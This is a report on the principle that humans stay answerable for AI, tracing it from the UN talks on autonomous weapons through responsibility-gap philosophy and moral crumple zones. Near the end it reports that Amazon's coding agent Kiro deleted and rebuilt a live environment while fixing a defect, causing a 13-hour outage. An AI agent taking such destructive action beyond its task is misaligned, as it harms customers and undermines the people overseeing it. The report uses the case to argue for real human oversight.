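# Human responsibility that cannot be transferred to machines: from weapons talks to general AI agreements

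## Where the principle was first written down

Non-transferable human responsibility is the idea that people remain answerable for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does, because they cannot pass that responsibility to a machine. Its best-known statement comes from United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without a person stepping in. Government experts there agreed in 2018, and again in 2019, that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". This is guiding principle (b) of eleven, called the weapons principle in this report.

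Related statements have since appeared in declarations on military AI, the AI ethics standard of UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), texts of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation of 46 states) and campaigns for international "red lines" on AI. The similarity alone does not show that their drafters took the idea from the weapons talks, because people who worked on robots and AI had written much the same thing before 2018.

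### A treaty that runs on consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from the early 1980s. It is a framework treaty, so its main text holds general provisions, and states add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict or prohibit, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 states parties, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

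States began to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, at first in informal meetings. At a review conference in 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and the group took over the discussions in 2017. The GGE is closer to a standing conference than to the small panel of specialists its name suggests. It is open to any state party, as well as to observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, add that states deliberately gave the group a broad and exploratory mandate. After three years of informal talks, states still held very different views of what the problem was.

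The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can veto a text. The texts the GGE has adopted therefore contain only what no government was willing to block, which can be far from what most governments wanted. Consensus also encourages drafters to choose wording that rival delegations can each interpret in their own way.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The weapons principle depends on two words, responsibility and accountability, that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms. Liability is a related third term. Suppose that a bakery's driver reverses a delivery van into a parked car. The driver is *responsible* because they caused the dent, and they may have duties as a result, such as leaving a note. The driver is also *accountable* to the bakery's manager, who can demand an explanation and dismiss the driver if it is poor. The bakery is probably *liable*, because in many legal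 systems an employer must pay for damage that an employee causes on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The bakery can owe money only because the law treats a company as a legal person, which means it holds rights and duties in its own name. A human being, such as the driver, is a natural person.

If software drives the van, the bakery can still pay for the dent, and the owner can still question the manager who bought the software. But it is much less clear who is to blame if the manager could not have foreseen the dent and the programmers had never heard of the street. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

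So a person can have one of the three without the others. Someone may have to explain, or pay for, an outcome they did little to cause. The eleven principles drafted in Geneva use the words "responsibility" and "accountability" but not "liability".

### The wording of 2018 and 2019

In 2018 the GGE drew up ten "possible guiding principles", which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin describe as the points on which several years of discussion had converged. In 2019 the group proposed dropping the word "possible" and adding an eleventh principle, on interaction between humans and machines. This was the only paragraph added, according to *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), a policy note by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons. The weapons principle therefore stayed as it was, but it gained standing when the meeting of states parties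 adopted the full list in November 2019.

The principle requires humans to retain responsibility "for decisions on the use of weapons systems" because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. It adds that this "should be considered across the entire life cycle of the weapon system".

The principle covers all weapons systems, not only autonomous ones. It bases a duty to retain *responsibility* on a claim about *accountability*, and the drafters did not explain the step from one concept to the other. The life-cycle sentence does not fit closely with this duty, because a weapon's life cycle includes design, development, testing and purchase as well as use, while the responsibility that humans must retain is for decisions on *use*. An engineer who chooses training data ten years before a war makes no such decision. Under this wording, states "should consider" whether that engineer is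 still answerable for anything.

Principle (d) partly fixes this. It requires states to ensure accountability for "developing, deploying and using" any emerging weapons system in accordance with applicable international law, partly by operating the system "within a responsible chain of human command and control". Militaries ordinarily hold people accountable through a chain of command. Each officer reports to a superior, and the law of war can hold commanders responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates. Under principle (d), an autonomous weapon is something a person in that chain operates, not a member of it. Similarly, under principle (i), policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology, that is, treat it as if it were a person.

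The group affirmed all eleven principles under an opening proviso, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A delegation that accepted the weapons principle in 2019 could therefore reject a treaty in 2026 without contradicting itself, and a delegation that wanted a treaty could accept the eleven principles without conceding that they were enough.

### How both camps could agree to it

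By 2019, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the states in the GGE agreed that international humanitarian law (the law of war) applies to autonomous weapons, that humans and not machines are accountable for complying with it, and that human responsibility for the use of force must therefore remain. They disagreed about the next step. Some thought the existing law was clear enough, and others wanted a completely new framework.

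A government that wanted a ban could argue for it from the weapons principle. If accountability cannot pass to a machine, then a weapon that chooses its own targets takes that choice away from humans, who alone can answer for it, so states should forbid such weapons. Brazil's delegation argued along these lines when it warned that their use risked diluting "the very concept of accountability". Austria, Brazil and Mexico held that ethics, apart from law, requires direct human agency in decisions about force.

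A government that opposed a ban could accept the same sentence as a reason to leave the law alone. It could argue that commanders and states already carry the legal duties, and that a machine, however clever, is equipment, so whoever orders its use answers for the result. On this view, there is no gap in responsibility for a treaty to fill. Russia and the United States even argued that autonomous weapons could improve respect for the law of war, for instance by allowing more precise attacks.

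The remaining disagreement is over whether it is enough that someone can be held legally responsible afterwards, or whether that person must also have had real power over what the weapon did. The weapons principle is compatible with both views, which is probably why a body where any member can block a decision could agree on it.

The choice of the word "responsibility" also helped. Most states spoke of "human control", the most common term since the talks began. Australia and the United States disliked it because people could interpret "control" in different and even contradictory ways, and the American delegation preferred "human judgement". At American insistence, the group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 final report. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and others had meanwhile proposed alternatives, including "human responsibility". States could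 affirm human responsibility without settling what type or degree of control a weapon needs at each stage of its life, which they failed to agree on in 2019.

Other principles in the list made it more acceptable to the sceptics. Under principle (h), states should consider how the new technology might help in upholding the law. Article 36 attributes this principle mainly to the United States. Principle (j) protects peaceful uses of autonomous technology from interference.

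Moyes is lukewarm about the weapons principle. He writes that it is useful, given the debate, to affirm that accountability cannot pass to machines, but that this is also, "arguably, something that should be taken for granted". He thinks those who need the reminder include some opponents of autonomous weapons. Campaigners often object that such a weapon could not apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. That rule binds humans, so the objection treats the duty as if it had already moved to the machine, which the principle rules out.

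He is harsher on principle (a), which affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons. No state had argued otherwise, so agreeing to it required no concessions, and he warns that assertions of this kind become "a comfortable mantra". The warning seems to apply also to the principle that human responsibility cannot be transferred to machines, since no state was proposing to hold a weapon legally responsible.

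Moyes also identifies a worry that neither (b) nor (d) covers. A military may authorise a system to operate with so much freedom that the commander stays formally *accountable* for the results without being reasonably *responsible* for them. The bakery's manager who loses a job over a dent that no manager could have prevented is in the same position. Moyes calls this a fault in human management, so he does not think the technology makes accountability gaps inevitable. But he thinks expectations will drift as armed forces adopt the technology, until responsibility and accountability are spread so thinly across an institution that "neither really fall anywhere at all". He thought British and Australian papers to the CCW pointed that way. The Australian paper described a "system of control" in which humans direct military processes at every stage from design to use. Such a system satisfies the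 life-cycle sentence on paper, but it may also ensure that no particular person answers for a strike.

### Earlier statements in AI ethics

The idea behind the weapons principle was in print months before the GGE finished its list in 2018. On 9 March of that year, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and "Autonomous" Systems*. The group wrote that moral responsibility "cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology". It put "autonomous" in quotation marks because it thought engineers were misusing the word when they applied it to devices. In moral philosophy, autonomy is the capacity of persons to set rules for themselves and live by them. An artefact without that capacity cannot take on moral responsibility, so the responsibility stays with people.

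The ethics group's principle closely resembles the weapons principle, but it concerns *moral responsibility* rather than the GGE's *accountability*, which needs a superior, a court or some other body able to impose consequences. The group was also addressing AI and robotics in general. It took up the demand for meaningful human control, which it noted had first arisen over weapons. Under this demand, people must keep enough understanding of a system, and enough power over it, to answer for what it does.

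The principles of robotics are older still. They came out of a 2010 workshop held by the United Kingdom's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and its sister council for the arts and humanities. The second principle begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The fifth adds that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. In one respect this goes beyond the GGE's sentence, which excludes the machine but does not call for the responsible person to be identifiable. The first principle deals with weapons separately, opposing robots designed mainly to kill or harm people, with an exception for national security.

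In April 2017 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments, adopted Recommendation 2102 on technological convergence, AI and human rights. The Assembly wanted guidelines under which responsibility and accountability lie with a human being whatever the circumstances. It specified that those who create, own or manage an AI system should not escape responsibility by pointing to the system's independent decisions. The recommendation used the terms "responsibility" and "accountability" together a year before the GGE did.

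### How to tell borrowing from coincidence

Many texts contain similar sentences, so a later text that keeps responsibility with humans may or may not draw on the Geneva talks. Three kinds of evidence can help to decide whether it does.

Shared wording is stronger evidence of a link between two documents when the wording is unusual. Many people could independently arrive at the idea that "humans are responsible for AI", so finding it in two documents proves little. A clause that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", followed by a sentence about the entire life cycle, is much less likely to appear in both by chance.

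*Explicit citation* is the most direct kind of evidence, because the drafters name what they used. But a text may cite the weapons talks for one idea and take its responsibility clause from somewhere else, so one has to check which idea the citation is for.

*Shared drafters* means that the same officials, governments or advisers worked on both documents. On its own, this shows little more than an opportunity for one document to influence the other. Governments take part in many meetings, and a diplomat who helped write one sentence may not have worked on the next.

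Dates are the first test of influence, because a text cannot derive from a later one. The British workshop took place in 2010, so it owed nothing to the weapons talks that opened in 2014. The Assembly's recommendation and the European ethics statement also predate the weapons principle. The ethics group says it drew on the wider weapons debate, so there is documented influence from the campaign for meaningful human control on a text about AI in general. No document shows influence in the other direction. The GGE's eleven principles do not refer to the ethics group, and they use the word "transferred" rather than the group's "allocated or shifted". The most likely explanation is that the two groups reached the idea independently after following some of the same arguments.

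A 2019 declaration is an undisputed case of borrowing. France and Germany, working through a grouping called the Alliance for Multilateralism, presented the eleven principles as a political declaration of their own. Article 36 points out that the content was unchanged. The declaration names the GGE as its source and attaches the principles, and both governments had sat in the GGE. Few later texts have all three of these kinds of evidence.

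### From guiding principle to draft clause

The principle is easy to trace within the CCW. In 2023 the states parties told the GGE to agree by consensus on what a future instrument should contain, while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. The group was to build on its earlier conclusions, including the guiding principles. In diplomatic usage, an instrument is any agreed text, binding or not. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the sessions went on.

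The weapons principle reappears in section V of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) The draft marks provisional consensus only, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is. Its authors altered the sentence in ways that are easy to miss:

- The bearers of responsibility are now "States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals", where the 2019 text had only the adjective "human". A state or an armed group can answer alongside its soldiers.
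- "Responsibility and accountability" together cannot pass to machines. The unexplained step from one concept to the other has gone.
- States and individuals "remain at all times" responsible, where the older wording was that human responsibility "must be retained".
- The decisions in question are those "with regard to LAWS". This is wider than decisions on use, and narrower than weapons systems in general.

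The change of verb from "retain" to "remain" may be the most telling. "Retain" implies that people could lose their responsibility. "Remain" describes a legal position that holds whatever anyone does, which suits governments that think the present law is complete. The life-cycle sentence keeps its weak wording, "should be considered", but fits better now that the main clause covers more than use.

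The text after that sentence is new and more demanding than anything in the 2019 list. States "must ensure individual accountability" for the use of autonomous weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command. They should provide interfaces that operators can understand, instructions, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. They must have effective internal procedures to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of war. An earlier section of the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the majority's. It lists ways to secure this, such as limits on how long, where and against what kinds of target a weapon may operate. These measures support the assignment of responsibility, because it is fairer to blame a commander who has understood the weapon, and whose superiors have confined it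 to one area for one hour, than one who has merely signed for it.

Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of campaign groups that wants a treaty, made a similar connection in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered to the GGE on 4 March. The statement welcomed the clause about machines but added the condition that responsibility and accountability can be meaningful only where there is meaningful human control. A government content with existing law could also welcome the clause but ignore the condition, much as in 2019.

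The group's last session ended on 4 September 2026 with a report adopted by consensus. The clause still had support late in the negotiation. In an automatic United Nations transcript, one delegation specifically welcomed the recognition that accountability cannot pass to machines, along with the human chain of command. When in den Bosch presented the report a few days later, he listed measures on responsibility and accountability among its agreed elements, according to the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complained more mildly that the report understated three years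 of progress, but called it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Which weapons the elements cover is unsettled, and the answer affects whose decisions a responsibility clause would reach. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari compares the adopted definition with earlier drafts. Those drafts referred to a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology, so a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery would fall outside, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted definition requires only that the components be "operating together" and capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target. The chair maintained that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network of sensors, analytical software and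 launchers, the parts that spot and confirm the target may change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination makes up the weapon. If Sari is right, it is also hard to say in advance who will have taken a decision "with regard to" that weapon.

The report has little legal weight, by design. On the final day, Turkey stated for the record that it could join the consensus only because the elements create no new legal obligations. Its delegate said, according to another United Nations transcript, that "must" refers to duties a state already has wherever it appears in the text. Turkey added that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The GGE recommended that the coming review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", repeating the 2018 proviso word for word.

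### The November 2026 review conference

The conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide how to proceed. Many governments wanted to start treaty negotiations. JURIST lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push, and cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued, as it had in September, that existing law already covers the technology. Its delegate had said then that there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

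Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the last days of the talks. He openly favours a treaty and is plainly irritated, but his account shows well how a veto affects a text. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday "protocol" became "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and during the night this was weakened to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

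On Saturday 21 November, the states adopted a mandate for the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than a decade of talks, given that the consensus rule had put a treaty mandate out of reach. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian body with a special role in the law of war, had pressed for a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026) and regretted that the states did not adopt one. Løvold advises governments that want such rules to pursue them outside the CCW.

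The states parties have postponed deciding the text's legal form until they finish drafting it. Eight years after the GGE first agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, the CCW still has no binding rule on autonomous weapons, and any one of its 128 members can block one.

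## What the claim means and the gap it leaves

Governments were able to agree that accountability cannot pass to machines partly because the statement leaves much unspecified. A civilian case shows this more clearly than a military one because no law of war or chain of command complicates it.

Suppose a benefits office reviews claims with an AI agent, a program that works through many steps without a prompt for each one. A private developer built the agent, and a government agency bought it and chose its settings. The agent selects payments to stop, and a clerk has to approve each stop before it takes effect. The agent mistakes a woman's back pay for a new salary. The clerk approves the stop, along with 399 others that day, and the woman cannot pay her rent.

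### Two readings of "cannot"

The claim that human responsibility cannot be transferred to machines can be a statement of fact, like "A stone cannot apologise", or a prohibition, like "You cannot park here". Somebody put up the parking sign because drivers can and do park there.

Read as a statement of fact, the claim means that machines are not the kind of thing that can answer for what they do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that holding someone morally responsible means treating them as a fit target for punishment or reward, and that punishment must make its target suffer. Destroying a guilty robot would make nothing suffer, so it would not be punishment. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* bases responsibility on conversation instead, arguing that a demand for an answer makes sense only if its target can understand it and respond. The legal ground is that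 an AI system lacks legal personhood, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, so a court cannot convict it.

Some of these grounds may last longer than others. A parliament could make software a legal person by statute. Sparrow believes machines will never suffer in the way punishment requires, but he does not try to settle the matter. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that only humans are responsible today, but that this could change if future systems came to act out of genuine regard for others.

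As a prohibition, the claim forbids people to shift blame to a machine, whatever the machine is like. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes one attempt to do so. Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot, which had given a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the passenger 812 Canadian dollars.

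Under the weapons principle, humans must keep their responsibility because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This reason has to be a statement of fact, since a prohibition on transferring responsibility would only repeat the duty. If accountability cannot pass to a machine, no state can break the rule by transferring it. But a state can still use a machine in a way that leaves nobody accountable.

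### Why "not the machine" does not mean "someone"

If the factual reading is true, the agent in the benefits office is not responsible for the missed rent, but it does not follow that the developer, the agency or the clerk is. There may be no responsible party at all, as with an earthquake. The word "transferred" obscures this possibility because it suggests that responsibility stays where it was until somebody hands it over, when it could also be lost without passing to anyone.

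The inference from "no machine is responsible" to "some person is responsible" requires the premise that someone is responsible for every harm of this kind. As a description, this premise is false. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost, as it does for other blameless accidents, through taxes and insurance.

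A legislature can make a version of the premise true by naming in advance who has to pay, as with the bakery's dented car, but this would settle only who is liable.

The premise can also be a condition that nobody may use a system unless someone could justly answer for the harm it does. Sparrow defends this condition for war. He thinks the minimum respect an army owes its enemies is that someone can answer for the decision to kill them, and that otherwise it treats them "like vermin". The condition does not guarantee that anyone is responsible, but it forbids an army to use the system if nobody is.

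The weapons principle contains neither the legal version of the premise nor Sparrow's, so each camp in Geneva could supply its own.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias starts from an ordinary rule about machines. He holds a person responsible if a candle they used properly burns down their house, but blames the manufacturer if the candle explodes. Instructions, whether printed or generally understood, pass control of a device from its maker to its user by specifying what it will do.

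He argues that the rule fails when a machine learns as it works. He imagines an office tower whose lifts adapt to how people move through it. One lift strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The executive did nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. The manufacturer also could not have designed out such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

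In Sparrow's much grimmer example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

Together, the two papers make the following argument:

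1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it (the control condition) and knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition).
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator or the manufacturer usually meets both conditions.
3. An autonomous machine will sometimes do things that neither of them could have predicted or prevented, even with every reasonable care.
4. So neither of them is responsible for those things.
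5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. So nobody is responsible. This is the responsibility gap.
7. In war, it must be possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths that a weapon causes.
8. So it is wrong to use such machines as weapons.

Matthias argues that the gap exists by looking at the humans involved, and leaves aside whether a machine could be responsible. Sparrow supplies the argument about punishment and the condition on just war. Matthias concludes that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so society has to find some way to address the gap in morals and law. Sparrow thinks armies can and should do without such machines.

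Sparrow considers which humans could be held responsible. Programmers are at fault if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, and the more a machine learns from experience, the more its programmers resemble parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer seems a stronger candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for the shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the weapons of 2007, but he thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be blamed themselves.

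*The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) restates the two conditions for engineers. Engineers lose some control over what a learning system does, and they no longer understand how it gets from input to output. This disrupts safety certification, because a regulator can test one conventional car and approve thousands built to the same design, but cars that continue to learn on the road will come to differ from the one tested.

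*The AI Criminal Mastermind* applies the argument to today's AI agents. Users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent, so it is hard to blame any one individual. This conclusion is weaker than Matthias's, because several people could still be responsible together. Complete control is also a demanding standard, which the bakery's driver did not meet either.

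The argument seems most vulnerable in its claim that nobody could have predicted the harm, because that depends on how one describes the harm. Nobody at the benefits agency could foresee that the agent would misread this particular woman's back pay. But suppose tests had shown that one stop in 200 is wrong. Then the agency knew that approving 400 stops a day would cut off about two people who were entitled to their money. Matthias dismisses such knowledge because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others. Kiener's *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era* defends Matthias's position better, arguing that a justified decision to take a risk, if neither negligent nor reckless, may not be enough to make someone responsible for the bad result. The dispute is then about whether the agency was justified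 in accepting two wrongful stops a day, which it can fairly be expected to answer.

### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think the idea of a gap is confused. Daniel Tigard poses a dilemma, which Danaher (2022) summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If the harm can be traced to humans, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. But in the second case Tigard concedes what worried Matthias, that there is nobody to blame. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions call for. Tigard has not shown that there is no such mismatch. He has sided with the theories over the intuitions, and the woman who lost her benefits might reasonably want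 a further argument for doing so.

*Find the Gap* attacks the control and knowledge conditions instead. People constantly act without full control or knowledge, and they still hold one another responsible. If a shortfall in either were enough to create a gap, there would be gaps throughout human life. The paper treats responsibility as a set of social practices, justified partly because they train people to become more responsible. This is a good reply to anyone who sets the two conditions very high, but it doesn't settle how much control and knowledge a person needs for blame to be fair.

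Porter's answer is that when people delegate a task to an autonomous system, the outcome remains attributable to them because they chose to delegate it, even though they may later lose control and foresight. This applies to those who designed and approved the system as well as those who deployed it. Attribution is separate from blame, which they deserve if they were negligent or if the system's purpose did not justify the risk it imposed. The benefits agency could therefore deserve blame for a system that worked exactly as tested, if saving clerks' wages was a poor reason to put people's rent at risk.

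Kiener goes furthest, arguing in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened. According to Kiener, people are answerable in this way whenever they cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they fulfilled that duty.

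He then applies this to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The crash would not have happened without both the software error and the tyres. Neither Carol nor Dan was at fault, but Kiener thinks each is answerable for the whole crash. One person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. An engineer, a tester and a regulator can each owe the victim an explanation, and none of them can use the others as an excuse.

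This seems right, but it closes only part of the gap. Matthias used "responsible" both for people who should be able to explain themselves and for people who deserve resentment or praise. Kiener's account provides explanations but doesn't identify anyone who deserves punishment. For Sparrow's bombed prisoners, sincere explanations of how everybody took care might not be enough.

### Companies, volunteers and gaps worth keeping

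Another approach accepts that no individual may be responsible and looks for a group that is. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new problem is one of two older ones. Either so many people contributed that responsibility is hard to assign to any of them, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, or the group itself is a responsible agent.

Groups had responsibility gaps long before AI. Suppose three managers must decide whether to hire a candidate, who has to be both skilled and experienced. Ana thinks the candidate is both, Ben thinks the candidate is skilled but not experienced, and Cleo thinks the candidate is experienced but not skilled. If they vote on each criterion separately, the candidate passes both by two to one and gets the job, although two managers would have said no. It is hard to say who is responsible for the hire. *Higher-Order Responsibility*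 (2025) surveys the formal work on such cases, including Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees's result that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" of responsibility only if it is a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. So an organisation that wants one clearly responsible individual for every decision may have to give that individual all the power.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses formal methods to prove that, under specified conditions, accountability is impossible in groups that mix humans and AI agents. Critics can still dispute the conclusion, but they now have to say which of the theorem's axioms they reject.

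Holding the organisation responsible works fairly well in practice. The benefits agency can explain itself, restore the payments, compensate the woman and change its procedures. But companies and agencies do not suffer, so they fail Sparrow's test for punishment just as robots do. If they can be responsible anyway, responsibility does not require suffering, and anyone who wants to exclude machines needs another reason. Christian List, whose work Danaher also summarises, suggests that some AI systems may resemble group agents closely enough to bear a form of responsibility themselves. A more conventional answer is that an agency, unlike a machine, has money of its own and employs people whom a court can summon.

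That answer assumes there is an organisation to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that may have no organisation behind them. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies, and the "manufacturer" may be a loose, decentralised collective of programmers. Someone may still be responsible, but the victim has no way to reach them.

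Another proposal is for a person to accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a military conflict. They think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous robot does, and they call this a "blank check". Consent makes it less unfair to blame someone who lacked control, particularly if the job comes with rank and pay to match, but it gives the volunteer no more control. The requirement of high standing matters a great deal because a junior officer whose superiors order them to sign has hardly volunteered.

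Danaher asks whether every gap needs filling. He is thinking of tragic choices, where a person must sacrifice one moral duty to another and is left with a moral stain either way. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. All three have drawbacks. If people pass the choice to a machine, no other human has to carry the burden, but this works only if they accept that nobody will be responsible in the old way. Danaher claims only that this is *sometimes* better, and warns that some systems make the burden heavier.

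Danaher's case is most convincing when every option is bad and somebody has to choose. A wrongly stopped benefit is different, because there was a correct decision and the office failed to make it. Responsibility can also be missing in several ways. A European Commission report on self-driving vehicles, which Danaher cites, distinguishes gaps in public explanation, blame, compensation, duty to prevent harm, and willingness to take responsibility. A society could accept having no one to blame for the stopped payments as long as the woman gets her money, an explanation, and some assurance that a named official has the duty to fix the system.

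### The moral crumple zone

Pressure to fill the gap can lead to the opposite failure, in which a person who had little control is blamed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At extreme angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever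 a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The pilots did make fatal errors, and Elish does not deny it. But the news coverage she examined focused on them, and mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish finds a similar pattern after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank.

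Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the story broke. She studies public perception rather than legal liability, so her cases do not show how courts divide the blame.

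Medsker and Virmani see the same pattern with AI agents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a live service. It deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That is partly fair, since people decide how much an agent may do. But Amazon had never extended its rule that two people must approve such changes to AI agents, which was the company's failure rather than one engineer's.

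In the benefits office, the clerk is the obvious person to hold responsible. But a clerk who makes 400 approvals in an eight-hour day without a break has only 72 seconds for each. Matthias dismissed human checkers in a footnote, arguing that if there were an expert to supervise every machine, nobody would need the machine. The office avoids this problem only because its clerk has no time to check the decisions properly. Medsker and Virmani write that for real oversight, the reviewer needs to know why the agent proposes an action and whether anyone can undo it, and needs time to think about it and a power to refuse that is built into the system. Without these, they argue, a human review step often serves mainly to shield the organisation from liability.

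Sparrow writes that an army can always declare the commanding officer responsible, but that it then risks a grave injustice to its own people. So a rule that some human must always be held responsible is not enough to prevent a moral crumple zone, and may even encourage one if the easiest way to comply is to name whoever was closest.

### Five elements of a responsibility clause

The texts that keep responsibility with humans add different things to the bare claim about machines. Five elements make them comparable:

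- *Exclusion of machines*: a machine cannot hold responsibility.
- *Assignment to persons*: some human or legal person must always answer.
- *Reserved decisions*: there are named decisions that nobody may leave to a machine.
- *Life-cycle scope*: the clause covers design, development and deployment as well as use.
- *Force*: whom the clause binds, and whether as law, recommendation or appeal.

Suppose the benefits office is subject to a clause that only rules out assigning responsibility to machines. The agency can no longer end its letter to the woman with "the system decided". That has some value, but the clause does not settle whether the developer, the agency or the clerk is responsible, and it leaves open the possibility that nobody is.

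Assigning responsibility to persons rules out that answer, but who is held responsible depends on the wording. If a "human" must answer, the agency will be tempted to put forward the clerk, whose name is on the file. If a legal person will do, the agency itself can answer, and it has the money and authority to put things right. A stricter clause would require the agency to identify the responsible party before switching on the agent, so that the woman knows where to complain.

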